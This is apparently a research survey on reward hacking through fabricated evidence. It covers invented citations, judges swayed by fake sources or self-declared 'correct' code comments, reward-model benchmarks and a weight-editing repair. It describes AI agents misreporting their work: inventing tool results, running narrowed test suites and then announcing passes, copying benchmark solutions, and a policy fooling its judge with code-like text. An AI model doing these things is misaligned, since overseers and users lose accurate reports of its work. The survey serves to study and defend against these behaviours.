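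Another, simpler explanation is that post-training makes models follow instructions, so a model that complies with a request for sources but can't look anything up will invent some. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't separate this from reward hacking and answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed too.

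### A scorer that counts citations

Naboulsi built a careless scorer to test whether it would favour this behaviour. The scorer was a small statistical model with four inputs: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers from Tülu 3 models, half of them post-trained, and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final release.

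The scorer preferred the final release in 86% of pairs. When Naboulsi kept only the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, with 856 ties. Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewarded the number of citations, not their plausible form.

The evidence on the number of citations is good, but this test provides little evidence about their form. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, so most pairs with equal counts must have had no citations on either side (at least 650 of the 904, by Naboulsi's totals). A scorer that judges only citations must return a tie on those pairs. In the 48 pairs that were not ties, the scorer chose the post-trained answer 38 times.

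Comparing OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning with OLMo 2 after DPO is a better test of form, because both versions cite often. When the two answers had the same number of citations, the scorer preferred the DPO answer 50% of the time. So form made no difference between those two stages, though it might between others.

A more basic limitation is that Naboulsi reports no human ratings of the answers used to train the scorer. If the labels only recorded which answers came from post-trained models, then the 86% means that citations make such answers easy to recognise, not that people or reward models prefer them. The paper calls the scorer a "preference model", which makes it sound closer to RLHF than it is. Naboulsi tested no production reward model. The Search Arena votes are better evidence that answers are rewarded for having more citations, since the votes at least come from people.

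### How hard it is to check a citation

All of these fabrication rates depend on identifying which citations refer to real works. Naboulsi first used a program that searched scholarly databases and CourtListener, a database of US court opinions. It classed 22% of the citations as real, 43% as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable, but it was right only 46% of the time on a sample of 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand. Such a program can't distinguish between a work that doesn't exist and one that is missing from the databases.

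A judge with web search then examined every citation the databases had not confirmed, which raised agreement with the hand labels to 96%. But calling every citation real would already have scored 88%, so Naboulsi labelled a harder sample of 150 citations with more fakes. On that sample, the whole procedure was 72% accurate, after weighting, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It caught 78% of the fakes.

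The judge called real citations fabricated more often than it called fabricated ones real. It was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, and in 48 of the 60 where it called a citation fabricated.

Database matches were less reliable than Naboulsi had assumed. Of 20 citations that the program had confirmed as real, 8 were fake. A fake citation can, for example, carry a real paper's identifier but a title and authors that don't match it. Naboulsi sent 6,852 of the confirmed citations to the judge, which reclassified 27% of them as fabricated. This correction raised the headline figure from 57% to 74%.

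The judge also became harsher partway through, although the mix of citations stayed almost the same. It classed 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500, when it often skipped its searches. For the rest, it went back to searching as before but still classed 50% as fabricated, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

Drift in the judge would do the most damage if the judge had become harsher on some prompts than on others. The main test for this showed no clear sign of it (p = 0.12), and a test across training stages showed none (p = 0.83). Another test, based on how much the judge had searched, showed a difference only for the prompt that allowed uncertainty. So drift probably did not cause the large effect of asking for citations. The exact percentages are much less certain, especially because only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand.

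Publishers' websites also blocked the judge from some medical papers. It had no access to CourtListener, so a quick search could confirm that a case existed without confirming the rest of the reference. The procedure did not check whether a cited work supported the claim beside it, so a real paper counted as a good citation even if it didn't support the claim.

These errors would matter more in training than in a survey. A reward based on this checker would penalize fake references but also some real ones, probably obscure ones most of all, and its standard could shift during the run. Researchers have still trained models against citation checkers, and a later section covers the results.

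The policy's internal activations, which an ordinary reward model never receives, may offer another way to detect fakes. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of Tülu 3 8B as it processed each citation. Given one fake and one real citation from unseen questions, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on this task. The result doesn't mean that the model knows a citation is fake, and it comes from one small, compressed model.

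### Fake references in front of judges

Researchers can directly test how a fake reference affects a judge by adding one to an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that fabricated citations could make language models' judgements less accurate, according to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ye and colleagues built CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve biases in judges. To test for authority bias, they attached an invented source to one answer in each of 150 pairs and compared each judge's verdicts before and after. All six judges were general chat models with grading instructions.

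| Judge | Same verdict after adding a fake source | Same verdict when simply asked again |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
| GLM-4 | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen2-72B | 78% | 90% |

The gap between the columns is a rough measure of the fake source's influence. It ranges from about 1 point for GPT-4 Turbo to 24 for ChatGPT. It counts every changed verdict, including those that went against the answer with the fake source, so it doesn't measure how often the source helped that answer. Ye and colleagues did find judges giving the citations as a reason for their choice. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

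Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which is based on common misconceptions. A language model added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and made the right answers plainer. The paper then measured how often a prompted judge picked the right answer.

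| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With a warning about false authority | After reviewing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

Under ordinary instructions, Gemma did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues give no scores for the same pairs without the added material, so these figures don't isolate its effect. But in another of their tests, which used TruthfulQA questions with confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones, the three judges scored 99%, 92% and 93%. Hard questions are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

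Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. Self-review fixed only 28 of them, while the warning fixed 62. In its reviews, the model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still classed its original verdict as unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning is easy to add, but the test was biased in its favor. The right answer was always the one without citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100%. These results don't show whether the warning made judges better at spotting fakes or just more hostile to references. To find out, Yin and colleagues would need to include right answers with genuine citations.

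Some judges react when references look wrong. Hou and colleagues gave four judges 169 pairs of answers, after damaging the reference list of one answer in each pair and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the damaged answer's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the judges. Wrong years in the past also lowered it more than years in the future, even though a future date is plainly impossible. So the judges were responding to something in the references, but they don't seem to have been checking whether the references were valid.

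Automated judges don't all favour more citations either. On the larger set of scientific questions, a lead of one standard deviation in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four judges specially trained as a generative reward model. The penalty was much smaller with Llama, and citation count had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. These figures, like those for the human votes, hold citation diversity fixed. All four judges favoured diverse citations more than people did.

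All of the scorers in these experiments were judges. The next section includes a test of reward models on legal answers with false authority.

### Fake citations for true claims

The experiments on judges mostly concern fake support for worse or wrong answers, but a policy can also attach an invented reference to a true claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorityBench, that includes this case. Its 220,564 prompts combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They also tested each claim without a citation.

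AuthorityBench tests how chat models respond to a claim, not how judges or reward models score an answer. Khurana and colleagues ran it on seven models and used another model, Qwen3-8B, to check each response for hallucinations against the known truth. When a claim is true, the main worry is that the model will deny it.

Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. Real citations also raised it in six of them, by 3 to 16 points, so most of the effect may come from the presence of a citation rather than from its being fake. The prestige of the journal named in a fabricated citation made no consistent difference.

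Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reason properly under pressure from authority. But the results for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fit better with a greater tendency to reject any claim that has a citation than with deference to authority. Fabricated citations lowered these models' error rates on false claims by 7 to 14 points, and raised their error rates on true claims more than those of the other models. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini don't fit this explanation, because fabricated citations increased their errors on both true and false claims.

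The paper also wrongly describes true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model. In its own figures, two models made more errors on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of those prompts, compared with 24% of true claims with fabricated citations. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 19% and 16%.

If judges share this suspicion, fake references could distort training even if judges never reward them. A judge might mark down a correct answer because it cites a source, and the policy would then learn to leave out genuine references as well as invented ones.

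## Matched pairs of sound and doctored answers, tested on eight reward models

Researchers can warn a judge about false authority, but a scalar reward model takes no instructions. They can test a reward model by checking whether it scores a sound answer higher than a doctored version of it. RewardHackBench, a benchmark released in June 2026, contains 1,203 such pairs in 13 categories.

### Building the pairs

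Of these pairs, 784 are about law. The benchmark's developers prepared the sound legal answers with attorneys. A language model wrote doctored versions, each meant to keep the original's length, structure and tone while adding one flaw. Reviewers then accepted, revised or rejected each pair.

The table lists the eight legal categories. The last column shows how many of the eight reward models had that category among their three or four weakest on a practice set of 157 pairs.

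| Category | What the doctored answer does | Models with this among their weakest |
|---|---|---|
| A1, Made-up Sources | Cites invented US cases with realistic details | 2 |
| A2, Legalese Padding | Adds legal jargon without substance | 2 |
| A3, Citation Inflation | Adds citations that don't support the answer | 7 |
| B1, Missing Elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 8 |
| B2, Burden Inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 0 |
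| C1, User-Aligned Reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 2 |
| C2, Safety Disclaimers | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 2 |
| C3, Hedge Stripping | Removes caveats that the law requires | 8 |

The other 419 pairs, in five categories, come from LLMBar, an older benchmark of polished answers that contain errors or don't follow the instructions.

In the legal pairs, the doctored answers are on average within 6% of the length of the sound ones, measured in words. But reward models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a case citation contains many tokens for its word count. In the practice set, doctored answers were 36 to 44 tokens longer in the Made-up Sources category and 28 to 43 tokens longer in Citation Inflation. A reward model's preference for long or short answers can therefore affect its results in the two categories most relevant to fabricated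 evidence.

Because the word count is held fixed, adding a citation also means removing other content. In the developers' example, a tenant who has withheld rent over mould and poor heating asks about defences and what steps to take. The doctored answer adds an invented Pennsylvania case and a section of California's civil code, but drops most of the advice about steps, such as filing a response on time and attending hearings. A reward model could score this answer lower for the missing advice even if the fake case had no effect on the score. As in Yin and colleagues' test of judges, a scorer that penalised every citation would also pass.

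### Which answers the models preferred

Averaged over the categories, the eight reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Results for single categories varied much more, from a high of 98% to lows of 34% in one of the false-authority categories and 21% for removed caveats. No legal category has more than 100 pairs, so each of these low figures has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, but both are clearly below chance. At 21%, a reward model gives the doctored answer the higher score in about four of every five pairs.

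Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that reward models penalise caution. In *One Bias After Another*, they tested five reward models, including one of the eight here, by putting an expression of doubt before some answers to questions with known answers. All five models scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant wrong one, and adding doubt to the right answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing caveats from a legal answer does more harm than removing this kind of doubt, because if a rule holds only "in most cases", an answer without that phrase misstates the law.

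Invented cases caused fewer failures than one might expect from the 34% figure. Two of the smaller models failed 13 and 10 of the 18 practice pairs in Made-up Sources. The category was not among the weakest for the other six models, and given how the developers chose the weakest categories, none of those six can have failed more than 7 pairs. Citation Inflation was among the weakest categories for seven models, but only the smallest model failed more than half of the practice pairs in that category. One model with 3 billion parameters failed all 20 practice pairs with removed caveats, and one with 8 billion failed 18.

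These reward models don't seem to raise the score of every answer that cites a case. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that they can detect fakes, because the doctored answers may also have lost useful content.

A model's size is a poor predictor of whether it resists doctored answers. The table below gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the sound answer, first in its weakest legal categories and then in the rest.

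| Reward model | Parameters | Weakest categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 52% | 88% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 59% | 90% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 46% | 85% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74% | 90% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 68% | 94% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 58% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 66% | 95% |
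| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 73% | 92% |

The two 3-billion-parameter models both started from Llama 3.2, yet they differ by 28 points in the first column, so their reward training probably made the difference. The better of the two did as well as the model with 20 billion parameters. Scores in the first column tend to rise slightly with model size, with a correlation of about 0.58 between the score and the logarithm of size. With only eight models, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The comparison is also rough because each model has its own set of weakest categories.

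The eight reward models do not include the strongest open scalar model of their generation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model first on its general benchmark, at 84.1%. The 3-billion-parameter version, which is in the table above, scored 74.7%.

### Removing a direction from the reward head

The developers of RewardHackBench also proposed a repair, called HARVE, which changes only the last step of scoring. A scalar reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, is the reward head, so the score is

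r = w · h

HARVE works on each reward model separately:

1. Score the practice pairs and pick the three or four categories with the worst results.
2. In those categories, keep only the pairs that fooled the model, meaning that the doctored answer scored higher.
3. For each category, subtract the sound answer's hidden state from the doctored answer's, and average these differences. The average is the typical shift that doctoring produces when it succeeds.
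4. Find the part of w that lies along these shifts, written Pw, and subtract some multiple of it:

w_new = w − α P w

The developers used 79 further pairs and RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, to choose the strength α for each model from values between 0 and 3. The weights in the rest of the model stay the same.

The second step, keeping only the fooled pairs, is essential because it guarantees that the reward head rewards the estimated shift. When the developers used all the practice pairs instead, 17 of the 31 shifts they estimated across the eight models pointed in a direction that the reward head already penalised, and removing those would have removed a useful penalty. The drawback is that this step leaves very little data, in some cases just three pairs.

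Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for legal substance and one for the appearance of authority. (Real hidden states in these models have 1,024 to 6,144 numbers, which don't have such neat meanings.) Let w = (1, 2), so appearance counts twice as much as substance. The sound answer has h = (2, 1) and scores 2 + 2 = 4. The doctored answer has h = (1.4, 1.8) and scores higher, with 1.4 + 3.6 = 5.

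The shift is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its product with w is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so Pw is 1 times the shift, or (−0.6, 0.8). The new weights and scores are:

| Strength | New weights | Sound answer | Doctored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | (1, 2) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| α = 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| α = 1.5 | (1.9, 0.8) | 4.6 | 4.1 |

HARVE multiplies the score gap along a removed shift by 1 − α. At α = 1, the two answers in the average fooled pair score equally, but individual pairs vary around that average, so many doctored answers would still outscore the sound ones. When α is above 1, the reward head penalises the shift it used to reward.

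The adjustment can also reduce how much a genuine citation adds to the score. In the example, suppose a genuine, relevant citation raises the second number by 1 and leaves the first unchanged. Without the adjustment, it adds 2 points to the score. It adds 1.2 at α = 1 and only 0.8 at α = 1.5. If real and fake citations shift the hidden state in similar ways, both add less to the score after the adjustment.

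### Gains and costs

On unseen pairs from the targeted categories, HARVE raised the preference for the sound answer by 21.1 points on average. The gain ranged from 10.5 points for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 to 32.3 for the smallest model. Scores in the untargeted categories also rose slightly.

HARVE beat the better of two fine-tuned versions by 13.7 points in the targeted categories, but the test setup favoured HARVE. The fine-tuning used the same 157 practice pairs, mixed with three or five times as many general ones, and ran for only about 120 to 180 updates. It also covered all eight legal categories, while HARVE concentrated on each model's weakest ones. A longer or more focused run might have narrowed the gap. The fine-tuned versions sometimes did better than HARVE in untargeted categories.

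On RM-Bench, most models scored about the same or better after the edit, with RM-Mistral gaining 20.7 points, but some scores fell. Raising α too far lowered performance on one benchmark or the other. RM-Bench isn't an independent check on the damage from the edit, because the developers used it to choose α, even though they describe it as a test on unseen data.

In a separate experiment, they estimated a "style" direction by comparing the hidden states of long and short sound answers. Removing only this direction lowered InternLM2-reward 1.8B's preference for the sound answer by 15.4 points in the model's weakest categories and 11.2 points in the others. Polish and detail evidently gave that model useful information about quality.

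Across all eight models, removing the style direction lowered the targeted results by 0.8 points on average, removing what was left of each shift raised them by 5.3, and removing the whole shifts raised them by 16.7. The developers conclude that the features behind reward hacking interact, but the share of pairs won can jump without any interaction. The reward head only adds up weighted numbers, so the contributions to a score gap add too. Suppose a doctored answer leads by 0.8, and removing either part of the shift takes away 0.5. Removing one part leaves the doctored answer ahead by 0.3, while removing both puts it behind by 0.2, so the sound answer wins.

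Fein and colleagues used a closely related method. They removed a direction from the hidden state and left the reward head alone, but for a given direction and strength the two edits are equivalent:

w · (h − αPh) = (w − αPw) · h

The methods differ in how they choose the direction, but Fein and colleagues' results are still a useful guide to what HARVE can fix. Their edits reduced biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer, with little effect on general accuracy, but failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred agreement 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. The edits could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right, and citations may pose the same problem.

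### Flaws that training finds

The pairs show how a reward model responds to flaws that someone chose in advance, but not which flaws a policy trained against that model would find, or how often it would find them.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an example of a flaw that such a list could miss. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written formula as the reward instead of a learned reward model. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with the largest weight on citations, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, but the model mostly stopped answering, which was more damaging. The share of responses with a final yes or no fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

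The formula kept rewarding length beyond the 256-token limit, so responses grew until they hit it. The answer was supposed to come last, so it was probably cut off. Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. None of RewardHackBench's categories covers a response that stops before its conclusion, so a reward model could pass every category and still reward this behaviour.

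The language model that wrote the doctored answers may also have left its style on them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a text is of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If attorneys reworked the sound answers more than the doctored ones, some of the measured preference could be for or against the language model's style. HARVE could then have learned to remove that style, and the gain would carry over to unseen pairs from the same language model but not to answers from a policy in training.

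A better score on fixed pairs may not lead to a better policy either. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and results with best-of-16 selection. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models, and those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results if they suited the policy. Some high-scoring models did badly because they had started from a different base model than the policy.

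Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether an edit to a reward model removed a bias or shifted the optimization pressure to another. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, edit and test data, but different starting policies. Test scores are identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet after training, true quality improves in some cases and falls in others, because the policies produce answers unlike those in the test data.

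They also showed the effect in a real training run, by subtracting a penalty for each token from a reward model's score. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. HARVE is less crude than a flat penalty, so it might do less damage, but it could also raise confidence and lower accuracy. A policy that no longer gains reward from irrelevant citations might learn to use confident wording instead.

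Lamparth and colleagues recommend using an edited reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and tracking features the edit did not target. HARVE's developers did neither, but Fein and colleagues tested their length edit with best-of-64 selection. The edit improved results on general prompts for four of five reward models and raised average accuracy on maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%.

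Training a policy against a reward model can expose far worse failures than those in the pairs. In *Reward Under Attack*, a policy trained against process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the maths right. Researchers can also use training to collect flawed answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find poor answers that scored well even with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, then added these answers to the reward model's training data.

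## False claims that code works or that tests passed

Checking whether a program works is often easier than checking whether a citation supports a claim, because anyone with the right tests can run the program. A judge that only reads the code can't run it, so a false statement that the code works may change its verdict.

### A comment that declares the code correct

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026, first released in 2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues measured how much a claim that code is correct affects verdicts on it. They took problems from a beginners' programming contest and collected 200 correct programs and 200 that gave wrong answers in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). They deleted all existing comments, then made altered copies that behaved exactly as before. One alteration added a two-word comment at the top declaring the code correct. They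 call its effect on verdicts "self-declared correctness" bias.

Prompted judges read the task and the program, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. They had no reference solution and could not run the code. The results for Python were:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted, without and with the comment | Wrong programs caught, without and with the comment |
|---|---|---|
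| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 63% → 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% → 54% | 93% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 64% → 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 81% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 84% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% → 46% | 95% → 72% |

All six judges caught a smaller share of the wrong programs in all five languages, with drops of between 7 and 31 points. Specialising in code did not protect CodeLlama 34B, which the team tested only on Python. With the comment added, it accepted every correct program and 98% of the wrong ones.

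The comment made most of these judges more lenient, but had less effect on their ability to tell correct code from wrong code. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 48 points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones without the comment, and 43 points higher with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap grew from 45 points to 48. If every program in a training run had the comment, the policy would therefore gain about as much from writing correct code as it would if none did.

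The comment matters more when only some programs have it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 28% of wrong programs with the comment but 12% of correct programs without it, so a policy trained against this judge would gain more by adding the two-word comment than by fixing the bug. With GPT-4o, fixing the bug helped about four times as much as adding the comment, although adding the comment takes no skill.

Claims of expertise had much less effect. Moon and colleagues wrote ten comments that each attributed the code to an expert and vouched for the result. With these, GPT-4o caught 61% of wrong Python programs instead of 63%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still caught 81%. Oddly, a bare label had more effect than a full sentence making the same claim. The label may look more like a dataset annotation, but the team did not test this. Comments attributing the code to a beginner had a larger effect, cutting Claude's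 acceptance of correct Python programs from 64% to 53%.

The comment may also sway a judge that does not treat it as evidence. Replacing the variable names with 24 random letters reduced Gemini's detection of wrong Python programs by 11.7 points, the same amount as the comment did. Moon and colleagues published an example in which a judge reasoned soundly about a wrong program that contained the comment, but then called the program correct.

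Asking the judge to write tests first helped only a little. In this experiment, which used Gemini on Python programs, the judge wrote test cases and then predicted how the program would handle them, since it still couldn't run code. The added comment reduced detection of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but it still raised acceptance of correct ones by about 8 points. Writing tests also lowered accuracy on programs without any added comment, from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge rejected more correct programs.

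All of these judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones make different mistakes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve current models review matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4o missed 37% of the wrong Python programs even without the comment, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A judge that finds bugs in ordinary code might still miss them in code labelled correct. The newer judges that Yin and colleagues tested were still vulnerable to false authority in written answers.

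### How often agents invent results

Moon and colleagues planted their false claims, but agents (language models that work through tools, such as a command line or a search engine) also make such claims without being asked to. Estimates of how often they do so depend heavily on what counts as a false claim.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) counted a run as fabricated only if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer still reported an action or result that depended on one. Gurram tested thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather or booking appointments. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. These are minimum figures, because the rule missed roughly 30% of the cases that a judge flagged.

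Much of the problem came from the software around the models. Of the 469 runs that proprietary models finished without a tool call, 462 had a tool request and a final answer written together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request, so the user got a guess at what the tool would have returned. When Qwen2.5-14B used its built-in format for calling tools, the share of runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. The rates therefore depend on the set-up as well as the model, but a training environment with the same fault could still reward the guesses.

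In 351 ordinary runs where the agent had used no tool, a majority vote of three judges accepted 39% of the answers, and GPT-4o mini alone accepted 52%. Gurram's verifier, which checks the tool records, rejected all of them by design. The judges had only a short description of the task to compare with the answer, so they could not tell a real temperature from an invented one. Human annotators with the same information made the same mistake. The majority of three annotators disagreed with the verifier on 18 runs, and in eight of these the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool.

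Current models seem to invent tool results less often, at least when they pass a task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used judges to review 3,810 runs that had earned full marks on five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the run doesn't demonstrate the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass is also a violation if there is evidence of how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to.

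On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the violation rate reached 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. In most of the violations, the agent copied the real solution from the project's version history. The code in those cases worked, so these figures are not rates of fabrication.

The category closest to fabricated evidence is "tool hallucination", which means presenting a failed tool call as successful or reporting the result of a call that never happened. In one case, a weather service returned an error, but the agent still supplied three temperatures, attributed them to the Japan Meteorological Agency, and used one in the calculation that the benchmark graded.

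That case comes from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Six models passed 1,937 tasks on it between them. The judges marked nine of these passes as violations of any kind and another 52 as otherwise unearned. Together these make up 3% of the passes, which is a rough upper limit on how common passes like that one are. The limit leaves out agents that invented a result and failed the task. The split between violations and other unearned passes is uncertain, because the paper's catalogue of violations includes two by Fable 5 on this benchmark while its table of results lists none.

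### Real tests, overstated results

Agents seem more likely to overstate a real test result than to invent one. Agents ran tests in 99.7% of the requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps.

Two of the cases Luo and colleagues describe are typical of how a real test run can support a false claim. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the full test suite and saw a failure its own change had caused. It then ran a narrower set without the failing test and announced that the tests had passed. In the other, the tests passed only when Python loaded an old installed copy of the software instead of the code the agent had changed. The agent had seen the changed code fail but still reported that all tests passed.

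Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found similar problems in ordinary work. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work. To see what such claims look like, they also classified 339 that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6% misreported the outcome of a check. In one example, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the next try. Invented test results may be more common than the 6% suggests, because users can't challenge a claim they have no reason to doubt. (Web agents also report progress they haven't made, which the next section covers.)

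A scorer that reads only the report has little chance of catching these claims. Access to the full record of the agent's work helps, but a judge also needs instructions on what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built a detector with the same model and told it to check for the kinds of error they had found in the admitted claims. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. One author labelled the claims and another checked the labels, so these figures also depend on their judgement.

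Even an honest report that all tests passed can be weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own last test run had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. Agents also tended to miss errors they had made earlier. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, 75.5% of the agents' passing test runs were on code that failed the hidden tests, compared with 28.7% when the previous stage had passed.

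A reward based on the agent's own test log would therefore be a poor guide to whether the code works, even if no agent faked a log. A later section covers rewards that run separate tests.

### A judge that failed during training

The evidence so far concerns finished models, but *Gaia2* (2026) reports that a policy learned to get past a judge during training. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar.

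Its scorer is a verifier that includes a judge. The scorer tries to match every action that changes something or sends a message to an action in a reference solution. Fixed rules compare details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to. The judge compares free text, such as the wording of a message, and is given the task, the reference text and the agent's text.

The developers used this scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the only action to check is the final message containing the answer. The policy learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In the published example, the message supposedly reports a count of the user's calendar events, but has what looks like unexecuted template code in place of the contact's name. Messages like this overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them even though it had the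 right answer for comparison.

The exploit probably appeared on search tasks because their reward depends heavily on one judgement of free text. Tasks with several actions usually also require exact details, which strange text can't supply.

The developers stopped the exploit by adding a second judgement of the message's style, using the same criteria for every task. They don't report how often the judge failed before or after the change. A style check makes sense here because the judge already had the reference answer and could compare messages with it again once the policy had to make them readable. The check would help less if the judge had no reference answer.

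### False test logs and trained reward models

No published experiment seems to have tested how a trained reward model scores material that includes a fake log of passing tests. Researchers have instead tested comments and claims, mostly on prompted judges. For example, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) gives three judges pairs of programs in which only one program has assertive comments or a long note justifying the code.

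*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Yang et al., 2026) describes a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what a tool would return. During training, the model learned to add unearned assurances of success to its predictions, which raised a judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. These predictions are close to a fake log, but the scorer was again a judge.

The nearest evidence on a trained scorer comes from *R2E-Gym* (2025), which fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether an agent had fixed a software bug. The scorer received the task, the final code change, and a record of the agent's thoughts, commands and tool outputs. It was trained on attempts already marked right or wrong, not on human preferences.

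The developers used the scorer to pick the best of 26 attempts at each problem, then retrained it with parts of the input missing.

| What the scorer received | Problems where its pick was correct |
|---|---|
| Code change and full record | 42.8% |
| Everything except the agent's thoughts | 41.4% |
| Code change only | 37.6% |

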